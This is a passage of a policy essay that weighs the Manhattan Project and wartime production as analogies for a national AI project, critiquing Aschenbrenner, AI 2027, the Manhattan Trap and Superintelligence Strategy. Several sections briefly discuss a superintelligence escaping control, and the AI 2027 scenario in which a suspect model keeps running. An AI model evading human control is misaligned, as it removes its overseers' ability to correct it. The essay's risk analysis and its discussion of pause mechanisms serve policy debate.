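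In wartime, the government could often get what it wanted just by placing orders, because a bomber factory had nobody else to sell to. AI companies have plenty of other customers, so officials would have to outbid them or use compulsion. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) describes how the president could use the Defense Production Act to direct so much compute to a government project that nobody else could train a leading model. The companies would stay in private hands, but the effect would be close to nationalization. She adds that a literal reading of the act seems to allow this, but that experts dispute whether it would be feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

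A government takeover of the AI laboratories would interrupt services that people and businesses use every day, which could turn voters against it. The Army's takeover of uranium research didn't carry this risk because nobody lost a product they used.

Secrecy would be harder too. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think a superintelligence project could not stay hidden as the Manhattan Project did. In June 1943, Truman's investigators began asking about a huge Army construction project in Washington State, which was a plutonium plant. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, asked Truman to leave it alone, and he did. In February 1944, Stimson told three House leaders what the money was for, so that they could get it approved without a debate.

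The government could run an open project instead, as it did with Apollo, but China could then follow the hearings.

### No agreed finish line

The scientists at Trinity knew within seconds that they had succeeded, but no comparable event would settle whether a project had built AGI. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who gave AI a 50 percent chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. They also cite writers who think AGI has already arrived. These views differ partly because people disagree about what "AGI" means.

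The lack of an agreed definition of AGI matters more for a crash program than for production mobilization. A country can order more chips without defining AGI, just as it ordered more aircraft without knowing which one would win the war. But Congress couldn't easily tell whether a crash program had delivered what it paid for. The program's director could declare success early to protect a reputation, or never declare it so that the funding continues.

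A project could adopt a narrower goal, such as building an AI that does a leading laboratory's research for six months without human help. Outsiders could check whether the project had met that goal, though they might still disagree about the quality of the research. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a different kind of checkpoint, in which technical staff report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, after each large increase in compute, and whenever a model shows a capability from a prepared list. These reports would help the leaders recognize when to worry, but wouldn't establish when the project was finished.

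### The German bomb

Fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939. German chemists had discovered fission, Werner Heisenberg was one of the world's best physicists, and Germany controlled uranium mines in occupied Czechoslovakia. In the spring of 1942, leaders of the American project thought the Germans might be up to a year ahead.

By then the German Army had decided that uranium wouldn't affect the outcome of the war and was giving up control of the research. On June 4, 1942, Heisenberg briefed Albert Speer, the armaments minister, who then supported modest reactor research. Thirteen days later, Roosevelt approved pilot plants and Army construction, and neither government knew of the other's decision.

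The Allies learned slowly that Germany wasn't close to a bomb. By early 1944, British intelligence doubted that Germany had a large bomb program, but Groves wasn't convinced. For the Normandy landings that June, American planners kept Geiger counters ready in case the Germans had spread radioactive material. In late November, an American intelligence mission called Alsos found a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg. The mission's scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no bomb and wasn't close to one. Groves wanted physical proof, which he got in April 1945, when the mission captured Germany's uranium and a small experimental reactor that had never sustained a chain reaction.

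None of this slowed the work at Los Alamos. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left at the end of 1944 because the reason for building the bomb had gone, but almost everyone else stayed. The Trinity test came ten weeks after Germany surrendered. An AI project begun out of fear of China could easily continue after the fear proved mistaken, because by then it would have a budget, a staff and new reasons to exist.

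The Allies mistakenly inferred from Germany's talent that it had a crash program. People can make the same mistake about China if they treat good Chinese AI models as evidence of a national drive for superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues find that China doesn't appear to be racing, at least in public. They quote the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They also cite an October 2025 news report that people in China had started to talk about superintelligence, so this could be changing.

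Intelligence estimates can also understate a rival's progress. In July 1949, American analysts thought the most likely date for the first Soviet atomic bomb was mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month. A rival is therefore not always further behind than people fear, though the German case does justify spending heavily to find out how far along it is. The chips and electricity that a Chinese crash program would need are better evidence than speeches, and much easier to detect than a physics laboratory in wartime Germany.

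### Is AI more like electricity or uranium?

Some critics accept nearly everything Aschenbrenner predicts about the technology but reject his political forecast. They argue that electricity, steel and computers all became essential to military power, yet the United States never merged those industries into a secret project. It bought what it needed and regulated some of the rest. The Defense Department paid for the early research behind the internet and left most of the network to universities and companies.

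Governments could protect military uses of AI without owning the AI industry, because they usually need to guard only the last few steps of making a weapon. A stealth bomber depends on electricity and aluminum, but knowing how to make aluminum isn't enough to build one. On this view, AI is also a general input, and it becomes a weapon only when an army combines it with secret data, special tools and its own plans, which the army can guard itself. Nuclear weapons were unusual because there was hardly any civilian demand for highly enriched uranium.

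The best reply is that a superintelligence might need very little adaptation. If the same model could design drones, break into networks and plan a campaign, a thief who copied its weights would have nearly all of those abilities. Because training it would be expensive, the government would also have a natural point of control, as it did with uranium enrichment.

The electricity comparison fits the AI of 2026 better, since companies sell much the same models to all kinds of customers. The uranium comparison could fit better if AI reaches the level Aschenbrenner expects. Even then, officials could impose security rules, demand a say in major decisions or reserve compute for defense without merging the companies. They might also act too late, when several companies and countries already have similar systems. A national project is therefore possible but not inevitable.

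### Calling AI an emergency

In international relations, to "securitize" an issue is to persuade people that it threatens their survival, so that they accept measures they would normally reject. Critics of "Situational Awareness" say that Aschenbrenner securitizes AI. He presents the government project as a prediction, but if enough officials believe that China is racing, they will race too, and China will have a good reason to respond.

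The political scientist Nathan Sears, whom Katzke and Futerman also cite, studied how great powers handled dangers to all of humanity, from nuclear weapons to the hole in the ozone layer. He found that they tended to fail when their leaders treated the danger as a contest between nations, as with the plans for international control of atomic energy after 1945. Of the three principles in Aschenbrenner's last chapter, only the third, "we need to not screw it up", is about a danger that all countries share. The first two are that superintelligence is a matter of national security and that America must lead.

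In a related argument about motives, Rendall and colleagues say that much of the lobbying about an AI race comes from technology companies, and that groups with inside information and something to gain have exaggerated foreign threats before. They allow that some people who promote the story of a race sincerely believe it.

Aschenbrenner's defenders can reply that a threat can be real even if somebody benefits from describing it. Szilard also called for an emergency program, and Germany had in fact begun uranium research. Treating AI as a security issue can also lead to useful measures that companies have neglected, such as protecting model weights from theft. If superintelligence is as dangerous as many of the critics believe, they will eventually want emergency measures too.

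The past two years suggest that the critics are right that race talk matters but partly wrong about its effect. The China commission's proposal led to no crash program, and the government approved large exports of advanced chips to China, which is hard to reconcile with a race. So far, people have mostly used race talk to argue against regulation.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman accept the main assumptions behind a race and argue that they are reasons not to start one. Their argument has six steps:

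1. The first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons.
2. States are rational, put their own survival first and know what superintelligence could do.
3. A rival that sees an American project coming will therefore regard it as a threat to its survival, and may attack it or steal from it.
4. Such a large advantage is likely only if AI improves extremely fast, which makes it harder to control.
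5. Whoever controls an AI that can defeat foreign armies could also overpower the institutions of their own country.
6. Each state is therefore better off if nobody races, and will hold back if it trusts the other to do so.

They conclude that the United States and China should agree not to build superintelligence and should verify that both comply. This is a strong answer to arguments for racing that count only the benefits of winning, but the inference can fail in several places.

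Katzke and Futerman say that the United States would have no reason to race if its rivals didn't yet take superintelligence seriously. But a government might race now because it expected China to start taking it seriously in three years. Szilard, similarly, wanted to get ahead of a German bomb program long before anyone could show that it was making progress.

Whether a threat would lead to an attack is also uncertain, because attacking a nuclear power endangers the attacker's survival as well. Katzke and Futerman answer that a rival might choose cyberattacks or a limited strike and hope to avoid a larger war. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over activity that looks harmless, but they think an attack would become much more likely if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way.

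The sixth step depends on what each outcome is worth. Katzke and Futerman give both states 10 points if neither races and 1 point each if both do. If only one races, the racer gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table matches this only if one reads the column player's score first.) Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p. Holding back is then worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better when

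10p > 1 + p, or p > 1/9.

A state would thus need only about 11 percent confidence in its rival, which is why Katzke and Futerman say that inspections needn't be perfect. But their scores make it only slightly worse to be left behind than to race. If superintelligence really gives its owner complete dominance, being left behind might deserve a much lower score:

| Score for the state left behind | Confidence needed to hold back |
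|---|---|
| 0 | 11% |
| −7 | 50% |
| −71 | 90% |

A fair reply is that a race might end in human extinction, so the score for racing should fall too. The threshold depends on the gap between losing a race and taking part in one, which nobody knows how to measure. A government confident that it could win and keep control might score racing while its rival holds back above 10. It would then race no matter how much it trusted its rival.

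Katzke and Futerman give their own example in which racing is rational. The United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its superintelligence, but a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If the two disasters are equally bad, the United States goes ahead. Racing stops being rational if the risks of war and of a coup at home add more than ten percentage points to the risk of going ahead, or if inspections cut the chance of a Chinese project to below 10 percent.

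Inspections have become harder to design since 2024. Katzke and Futerman expected a superintelligence project to stand out from civilian AI because it would need the largest data centers. By 2026, the largest data centers were training and running commercial products. Inspectors could still count chips, but they would struggle to distinguish work on a commercial chatbot from work toward superintelligence.

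### Would rivals sabotage it?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence would provoke an attack of some kind. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They imagine the project as a desert compound full of chips and leading researchers, many of them Chinese citizens, that satellites could easily find. They argue that China wouldn't wait to see whether the Americans gained control of the world or lost control of the AI, since either outcome would threaten China.

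*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. It calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A worried rival would start with spying and then secretly damage training runs. If that failed, it might openly attack the cooling or power systems, and finally bomb the data center. Building the data center underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, without stopping hackers or disloyal staff.

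The Second World War provides a good precedent for sabotage, but also a reason for caution. In February 1943, Norwegian commandos blew up equipment at the plant that supplied Germany with heavy water, which its physicists wanted for a reactor. The raid succeeded, but the German bomb program it targeted hardly existed. A country that attacks on bad intelligence could start a war over a commercial data center.

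The Allies were also already at war with Germany, so they had little to lose by attacking. Peacetime governments have been more careful. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that American officials considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. The officials decided against it, even though China had no bomb to retaliate with. The Soviet Union knew about the Manhattan Project and chose to steal from it. Theft may be the more likely response to an American AI project too, because stolen model weights would help a rival catch up, while sabotage would only delay the leader.

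Deterrence would also suffer from the lack of a clear endpoint, since experts can't agree on what AGI is. A rival would have to decide when an AI project had become dangerous enough to attack, whereas everyone can recognize a nuclear launch. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to spell out in advance how they would escalate, and to allow inspections that distinguish ordinary AI services from threatening projects.

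Hendrycks and colleagues are more convincing when they worry that a government afraid of losing a race might accept a chance of 10 percent or more that its AI will escape control. They contrast this with Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project. Oppenheimer consulted him about the possibility that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and Compton later recalled that he would have stopped the work if the chance had been above about three in a million. They spoke in the summer of 1942, when the Germans still seemed to be ahead, not after Germany's defeat, as Hendrycks and colleagues write. Compton said it was better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. So even a frightened government can limit the risks it will take to win.

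Hendrycks and colleagues reject a crash program for superintelligence but want the United States to make more AI chips and drones at home, which is closer to wartime production mobilization.

### One project or several?

Even if the American government accepted that there was a danger from abroad, it would still have to decide whether merging the laboratories would help. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) gives the question its most careful treatment, and also rejects the claim that a merger is inevitable. It finds that a merger would probably reduce racing among Western companies, but that the effect on China is harder to predict. Pooled compute could lengthen the American lead and leave more time for safety work, but bureaucracy could cancel out the gain, and China might respond by merging its own laboratories or blockading Taiwan.

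It is just as hard to predict whether a single project would reduce theft. It would have fewer systems to defend and more government help, but it would also be a much more valuable target for spies. If it became bigger than all the separate projects would have been combined, it could have more employees and buildings to protect.

Forethought tentatively opposes a merger because it would concentrate power. Competing companies have to sell their best systems to stay in business, so the public gets access to them, and each company has experts who can expose another's misconduct. A single project could choose to license its models to other firms and accept outside checks, but its leaders could reverse that choice once they had enough power to ignore objections.

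People who favor a merger have two good replies. If one badly built superintelligence could cause a catastrophe, each additional project adds another chance of building one. And if several projects have similar technology, that technology is only as secure as the least secure project. These replies are strongest if AI is very hard to control or very easy to misuse. If AI is fairly easy to control, the people in charge of a single project become the greater danger.

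The choice also depends on who would run the project, which nobody can specify in advance. A merged laboratory under Groves and Oppenheimer would differ from one under officials who don't believe AI is dangerous. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes limiting the damage with a board of technical experts that has legal authority from Congress to block the training of new models. Any worried engineer could also trigger an emergency pause. This might work if Congress created the board before the project had achieved anything. The Manhattan Project had no such board, and by 1945 few people in Washington could have stopped it.

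Governments could also share a project, the subject of Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026). Its researchers published the series partly as unfinished work and don't plan to take most of it further. Forethought has also discussed an "Intelsat model", which treats AGI as commercial infrastructure instead of as a weapon or a science project. Intelsat was a consortium that the United States and its partners formed in 1964 to run communications satellites. The model suits 2026 better than Los Alamos does, because it assumes paying customers and needs neither a war nor much secrecy. But AI companies already have a great deal to lose, while no private company had a large satellite business when Intelsat started.

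## Do the writers apply the wartime comparison consistently?

Most writers who compare AI with the American war effort keep some parts of the history and drop others. Every analogy does this, and it matters only when the missing parts would change the conclusion. A fair comparison meets four conditions:

- It uses the same case for costs as for benefits. If the war shows how fast factories can grow, it also shows what households gave up.
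- It has a stated starting date, since the Manhattan Project took anywhere from two and a half to six years depending on where the count begins.
- It names the similarities that produced the result. Shared urgency isn't enough if the speed came from idle workers and a guaranteed buyer.
- It counts failures along with successes.

These conditions suggest five tests for "Situational Awareness", *AI 2027*, the China commission's 2024 recommendation and Epoch AI's calculation. The four have different purposes, and readers shouldn't expect a half-page recommendation to discuss gasoline rationing. But the commission asked Congress for money, so it had more reason to mention the cost than someone writing a story.

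### One war, two models

Aschenbrenner often switches between the crash program and production mobilization as comparisons. "Situational Awareness" opens its chapter on the trillion-dollar cluster with the physicist Niels Bohr's 1944 remark that the United States had turned the whole country into a factory to build the bomb. Bohr was exaggerating, since the Manhattan Project took about 1 percent of federal spending at its peak. Later in the chapter, Aschenbrenner calls the project surprisingly small at 0.4 percent of GDP, and soon after he cites war borrowing of over 60 percent. A national AI project looks cheap if the Manhattan Project is the model, while the borrowing figure makes almost any later budget look normal.

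The director in Situational Awareness' *The Project* has to build AGI quickly and also put the economy on a wartime footing to make chips. Those jobs conflicted in 1942. Bombers and tanks were taking materials the Manhattan Project needed, so one of Groves's first acts was to press the War Production Board for a higher priority rating. A director in charge of both the laboratory and the chip supply would avoid that conflict, but nobody else could turn down an unreasonable request.

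The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is also inconsistent. It calls for a program like the Manhattan Project, but the measures it proposes come from weapons procurement.

Kokotajlo and colleagues are more consistent. They use the Second World War as the comparison for factories and the Cold War for the mood in Washington. Berg and Ho compare their AI project only to crash programs, although they give it a peak-year budget in each of three years. This makes little difference for the Manhattan Project, because three years at 0.4 percent of GDP add up to 1.2 percent of one year's output, and the real project cost about 1 percent ($2.2 billion, when GDP was around $225 billion).

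### When the clock starts

Aschenbrenner measures from Einstein's letter in 1939 to December 1941, which he takes to be the launch of the full effort. "Situational Awareness" also says that the British concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, and that American officials ignored their report for months. The finished MAUD report reached Bush in July and Roosevelt heard about it in October, so the delay was shorter than it sounds. Still, Aschenbrenner wants to show how slowly governments notice a technology, and 1939 is the right starting point for that. He doesn't continue to the Trinity test, so he gives no historical support for how quickly The Project would deliver superintelligence once it had begun.

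*AI 2027* gives no dates for the wartime conversion. Alexander separately gave a figure of three years, but he counted from the decision to build Willow Run, which leaves out the foreign and "educational" orders that had already started the expansion. The equivalent for robots would be a large industry that had started expanding well before superintelligence arrived.

The Commission gave no starting date, cost or deadline.

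Berg and Ho openly assume full funding, but their dates are tight. A 100-day training run that ends by December 2027 has to begin in September. Three full years of purchases before that would have started in September 2024, nine months before they published. The project could make up the difference by taking over chips that companies already owned, which Berg and Ho also consider.

### The missing controls

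The war economy depended on controls that affected every household. In April 1942 the government froze most prices at their March level. It also rationed tires, gasoline, sugar, coffee and meat. The tax on excess profits eventually reached 95 percent, and the top rate of income tax reached 94 percent. Factories were paying good wages to make military goods that workers couldn't buy, so without controls and taxes, people would have bid up the prices of the remaining goods, including the materials for bombers.

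Aschenbrenner wants a wartime footing without wartime controls on business or the public. "Situational Awareness" asks Washington to remove restrictions on business, and the strict rules in *The Project* apply to the researchers rather than the public. He ends the chapter by telling readers that the stock market hasn't come close to pricing in the growth ahead for chip companies such as Nvidia. If the wartime comparison held literally, investors might not keep much of the profit from that growth, because in 1943 the US government renegotiated contracts and taxed away most exceptional profits.

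He could reasonably reply that the country doesn't need rationing to invest 3 percent of GDP, his forecast for 2027. That reply is much less obviously right for the $8 trillion a year he expects around 2030, even if other countries pay for part of it.

Kokotajlo and colleagues mention that wartime governments redirected raw materials from consumer products to military ones. But in their story, some of the new capacity goes to consumer goods, and workers come to the robot factories for very high pay, whereas the government froze wages in 1942. They can partly justify this because their zones soon grow fast enough to supply themselves. In the first year, though, the zones would be buying the same steel, motors and transformers as everybody else.

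Berg and Ho suggest a control, requisitioning power from nearby plants, but play down its effects. In a note, they add that the Manhattan Project forced homeowners to move, "so that's also a possibility". They expect local people to notice very little. Beyond the power developers had already planned for each site, they calculate that a 7.4-gigawatt cluster would need about 2 percent of Texas's generating capacity if built at Abilene, or about 6 percent of Pennsylvania's if built at Homer City. But Berg and Ho wrongly applied a utilization factor to power. Without it, the cluster would need up to 18.5 gigawatts, and the shares would rise to 10 percent in Texas or 29 percent in Pennsylvania, where people would notice.

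The Commission's priority rating is also a wartime control, because it makes other buyers wait longer. The recommendation does not identify those buyers.

### Forecast, advice and the power to stop

Three of the four writers keep forecasts and recommendations apart. Berg and Ho say they are doing neither. The Commission only recommends, and Kokotajlo and colleagues only forecast, though they say that choosing to slow down, as in their second ending, is better than choosing to race. Aschenbrenner combines prediction and advice in "Situational Awareness" when he calls The Project "the necessary, indeed the only plausible, response".

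Wartime agencies also used their powers to shut down industries. Besides ending car production, the War Production Board closed most of the country's gold mines in October 1942 so that the miners could dig for copper and other war metals. It did this to help weapons production, not because gold mining was dangerous. An AI project would need the power to halt its own main work, which is harder to ask of an organization created to do that work quickly.

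Aschenbrenner recognizes that the project may need to pause. The officials in his scenario consider delaying training by three months, and he wants to merge the laboratories partly because rivals would struggle to agree on a pause. But he doesn't say who could order the delay or which test results would require it. He is firmer about stopping other people's projects, since he wants the United States to enforce a nonproliferation regime if necessary. Hastings-Woodhouse's plan for a similar project includes an emergency pause, so a centralized project can provide for one.

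*AI 2027* covers stopping in the most detail. Officials and the company agree on an emergency shutdown system for data centers, and a joint committee has the authority to stop using the suspect model. In the race ending, the committee votes 6 to 4 to keep using it, because China is two months behind and the evidence is inconclusive.

By the summer of 2026, some people at AI labs were citing the Manhattan Project as a reason to slow down. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the OpenAI scientist Alex Zhao compared the AI race to the project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. Fortune (2026) reported that the labs wanted government backing for a slowdown, because any company that slowed down alone would fall behind less careful rivals. Like Aschenbrenner, they wanted the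 government to coordinate the industry, but to slow AI development rather than speed it up.

| Test | "Situational Awareness" | *AI 2027* | The Commission | Berg and Ho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to one wartime model | No. Cites programs at 0.4% of GDP beside war borrowing of "over 60%" | Yes. Converts factories in a way "similar, except faster" | No. A "Manhattan Project-like program" made of procurement measures | Yes. Sets the budget by the peak of the Manhattan Project or Apollo |
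| States when the clock starts | Yes. Einstein's letter of 1939, to a launch dated too early | No. Gives no dates for the wartime conversion | No. Gives no start date or deadline | Yes. Assumes "ample investment and political support" from the start |
| Accepts wartime economic controls | No. Wants American business "unshackled" | Partly. Describes redirected materials, but offers "eye-popping salaries" | Partly. Wants a "DX Rating", without saying who would wait | Partly. Requisitions power, but "Locals would barely feel the impact" |
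| Separates forecast from advice | No. "Not normative, but descriptive", yet also "the only sane one" | Yes. "Not a recommendation or exhortation" | Yes. Makes only a recommendation | Yes. "Not a policy recommendation", and no prediction |
| Allows for stopping the work | Partly. Officials consider a delay of "3 months", with no rule for deciding | Yes. An "emergency shutdown system" and a committee vote | No. The aim is "racing to and acquiring" AGI | Not discussed |

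"Situational Awareness" does worst on these tests, partly because it attempts the most. Berg and Ho avoid several of them by assuming away the politics. That is fair for a calculation, but it means their result is not evidence that a project would go well.

### The precedents that went badly

The Manhattan Project is famous because it worked, so anyone who wants to know how crash programs usually turn out also has to look at less famous ones and at what happened after the money was spent.

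"Situational Awareness" lists British railway building in the 1840s and American telecommunications in the late 1990s as precedents for investment on this scale. It also lists Germany in the First World War and Japan in the Second among heavy wartime borrowers. Aschenbrenner doesn't mention that British railway shares lost more than half their value between 1845 and 1850, that the telecommunications boom ended in a wave of bankruptcies, or that inflation later destroyed most of the value of both countries' war debts. The railways and cables remained useful, so the cases do show that a country can build this much, but also that the people who pay for it can lose their money.

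Three later American programs used the wartime comparison more directly.

| Program | Wartime comparison | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| War on cancer, 1971 | President Nixon cited the effort that split the atom | Advocates hoped for a cure by 1976 | The cancer death rate, adjusted for age, rose until 1991 |
| Synthetic fuels, 1980 | President Carter cited the wartime synthetic rubber program | 500,000 barrels a day by 1987 | Contracts for 9,500 barrels a day by 1984, and abolition in 1986 |
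| Operation Warp Speed, 2020 | President Trump cited the Manhattan Project | 300 million vaccine doses by January 2021 | Two authorized vaccines and about 64 million doses released by the end of that month |

The synthetic fuels program is the closest parallel to an AI buildout because it also depended on huge plants, private companies and government guarantees. After the second oil shock, Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to help companies make oil and gas substitutes from coal and shale. According to *The Death of Synfuels*, by the economist Hans Landsberg in *Resources*, Congress set aside $88 billion, with almost $20 billion available at once. Congress based the total on rough estimates of what a tax on oil profits would bring in.

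Landsberg thought the 1987 target was never realistic. It required about ten plants, each producing 50,000 barrels a day. Nobody had built one, and each would cost $3.5 to $4.5 billion, employ perhaps 4,000 people and use untested technology. Only two large plants were under construction at the start of 1983, according to Resources' *Synfuels*. Both had received government help before the corporation existed, and together they would produce the equivalent of 32,000 barrels a day. That February, the Congressional Research Service (1983) wrote that even 30,000 to 60,000 barrels a day by 1987 would be a major achievement.

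The corporation itself did worse, according to a federal review, *Synthetic Fuels Corporation's progress in aiding synthetic fuels development*. It had signed contracts for two projects, which together covered less than 2 percent of the target. The corporation planned to commit up to $14.8 billion to about 12 projects, which would have raised the total to 132,000 barrels a day. At the same cost per barrel of daily output, the 1992 goal of two million barrels a day would have taken $224 billion, two and a half times the full budget.

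Falling oil prices did the most damage. Companies had expected prices to keep rising, and they began to abandon their projects when prices weakened in 1982. GAO's *Synthetic Fuels* (1985), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the Great Plains plant in North Dakota, which turned coal into gas, had met its production criteria for commercial operation. Its owners still defaulted on a $1.54 billion loan that the government had guaranteed. The wartime rubber makers whom Carter cited, by contrast, had no cheaper competitor because Japan had cut off most of the world's natural rubber. The government also bought what they made.

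A government that guaranteed a market for AI data centers would take a similar risk. The data centers could work perfectly and still lose money if better algorithms reduced the need for chips or if customers wouldn't pay enough for the results. Landsberg thought the synthetic fuels program should have made learning its main goal, and that the production target only distorted the work. He also warned that abolishing the program might be unwise, since he expected synthetic fuels to become competitive as oil prices rose again and experience lowered their cost.

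Operation Warp Speed is the success in the table, even though it missed its first target by a wide margin. The government supported six vaccine candidates and paid companies to manufacture doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Groves had made a similar bet on three ways of producing bomb material. Warp Speed also benefited from years of earlier research on coronaviruses and on messenger RNA, the technology behind the first two vaccines.

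Warp Speed also allowed for pauses, which makes it a better model than the bomb project for some purposes. The American trial of AstraZeneca's vaccine paused for about six weeks in the fall of 2020 after a participant became ill, and Johnson & Johnson's paused for nearly two weeks. Independent monitors and the Food and Drug Administration could hold up one candidate while the others continued. If AI development were merged into a single laboratory, a pause would stop everything, so the people in charge would be under more pressure to avoid one.

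Three programs are too few to give a success rate, but they suggest asking whether the science is ready, as it was for vaccines in 2020 but not for cancer in 1971, and whether anyone will pay what the product costs to make. Fear of Germany made the second question irrelevant for the bomb.

### "World War AI"

Ben Hunt, who writes the investor newsletter Epsilon Theory, uses the same history in *World War AI* (2025) to argue against the buildout. He thinks promoters of AI can't win the public over with its benefits, so they will present it as a national emergency that requires sacrifice. As early evidence, he cites his company's media tracker, which showed the argument that America must spend heavily on AI to compete with China reaching a record level in November 2025.

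Hunt discusses the war's effect on consumers, which the other writers leave out. The US government took labor, capital and energy away from consumers, then controlled prices and rationed food and fuel when shortages followed. He expects the AI buildout to have a similar effect. Money that investors lend to data centers isn't available for mortgages or small businesses, and data centers' demand for electricity raises its price for everyone else.

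He supports this by comparing the spending. The United States spent $296 billion on the war over about four years, which he converts to about $4 trillion today. He expects the country to spend the same amount, "somewhere between $4 trillion and $5 trillion", on AI and data centers over the next four years.

The war figure is about right. Converting $296 billion in the same way as the Manhattan Project's cost gives $4.4 trillion. Adjusting it for consumer prices, which have risen faster, gives about $5.5 trillion. The AI figure looks high. The four largest spenders plan to spend about $730 billion in 2026, and analysts expect the biggest cloud companies to spend a little over $1 trillion in each of the following three years. Those sums total $3.9 trillion worldwide, of which about $2.7 trillion would be in the United States. Other companies and power suppliers would have to add at least $1.3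 trillion to reach Hunt's range.

Even if both figures are right, the same amount of money is a smaller sacrifice now because the economy is so much larger. Hunt acknowledges this and puts the AI spending at "only" about 15 percent of GDP. But he divides four years of spending by one year of GDP, much as Aschenbrenner does with war debt. Over four years, AI would take 3 to 4 percent of output, compared with about 36 percent for the war from 1942 to 1945. AI spending on that scale can raise some prices without requiring a war economy.

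His description of wartime hardship also needs some qualification. Official statistics show that total consumer spending, adjusted for inflation, was slightly higher in 1944 than in 1941. Economists distrust these figures because price controls hid some of the inflation and many goods were unavailable or worse than before. Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with his suggestion that the country was close to widespread hunger.

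Hunt makes a better case on electricity. He estimates that American data centers used 175 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4 percent of the national total, and projects that they will use 1,250 in 2030. If all other use grows by 2 percent a year, the country will need about 5,640 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 4,000 in 2023. Supply would have to grow by 5 percent a year, and he says growth of 2 to 3 percent is good for a single year. At 3 percent a year, the country would be about 160 terawatt-hours short in 2030 even if all other use stayed at its 2023 level.

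He concludes that building enough power plants is impossible, which is too strong, since American electricity use grew by about 7 percent a year in the 1950s and 1960s. But large turbines are mostly sold out through 2030, so he is probably right that some households will pay more for electricity. He also forecasts scheduled brownouts and price controls, which would happen only if the data centers were finished on time and the power plants were not. Companies that couldn't get power would more likely delay their data centers.

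The evidence on credit is weaker. Hunt cites a New York Fed survey in which lenders were rejecting credit applications at the highest rate since the survey began and turning down over 45 percent of mortgage refinancing requests. Higher interest rates and less creditworthy borrowers could explain this even if data centers had no effect, and he doesn't try to separate the causes.

He also argues that the war at least created jobs, whereas AI is meant to eliminate them. The contrast is fair in the long run if AI does what its developers hope. For now, though, the AI buildout is competing for electricians and turbine installers, as the war effort did for welders.

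### What one example can prove

Writers who use the wartime comparison can answer much of this criticism by claiming less. A precedent doesn't have to match in every respect to show that something is possible. If a skeptic says that no government could go from a $6,000 research grant to an entire industry in six years, the Manhattan Project disproves that, and the failure of synthetic fuels doesn't matter because a single success is enough.

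Some of the claims already take this form. "Situational Awareness" concludes from its list of precedents only that $1 trillion a year of AI investment "would not be unprecedented", and the railways support that conclusion whether or not their shareholders profited. Berg and Ho describe Egypt's rapid construction of gas plants as a "proof-of-possibility". The same defense applies to the claims that an indifferent government can become a committed one within a few years and that factories can multiply their output of a known design more than a hundredfold in three years.

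A precedent shows what is possible under the conditions of its time. Ford built a bomber an hour in a country that had banned new cars, frozen wages and promised to buy every aircraft. Someone who claims the same speed is possible without those measures needs a different example. Private AI spending in 2026 is a good example for funding, since companies raised the money without war bonds or rationing. It is weaker evidence that turbine production can speed up, because buyers already have the money and are still waiting for turbines.

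The defense can't justify the word "inevitable". To show that governments will take over a powerful technology, Aschenbrenner would need to count the cases where they could have and didn't, including electricity and the internet. The defense also doesn't support a recommendation, because a crash program can be possible but not worth doing.

The wartime comparison supports only part of the argument in *AI 2027*. Willow Run shows that people could go from a sketch to mass production in about three years, but the wartime record doesn't show that superintelligent managers could do it in one.
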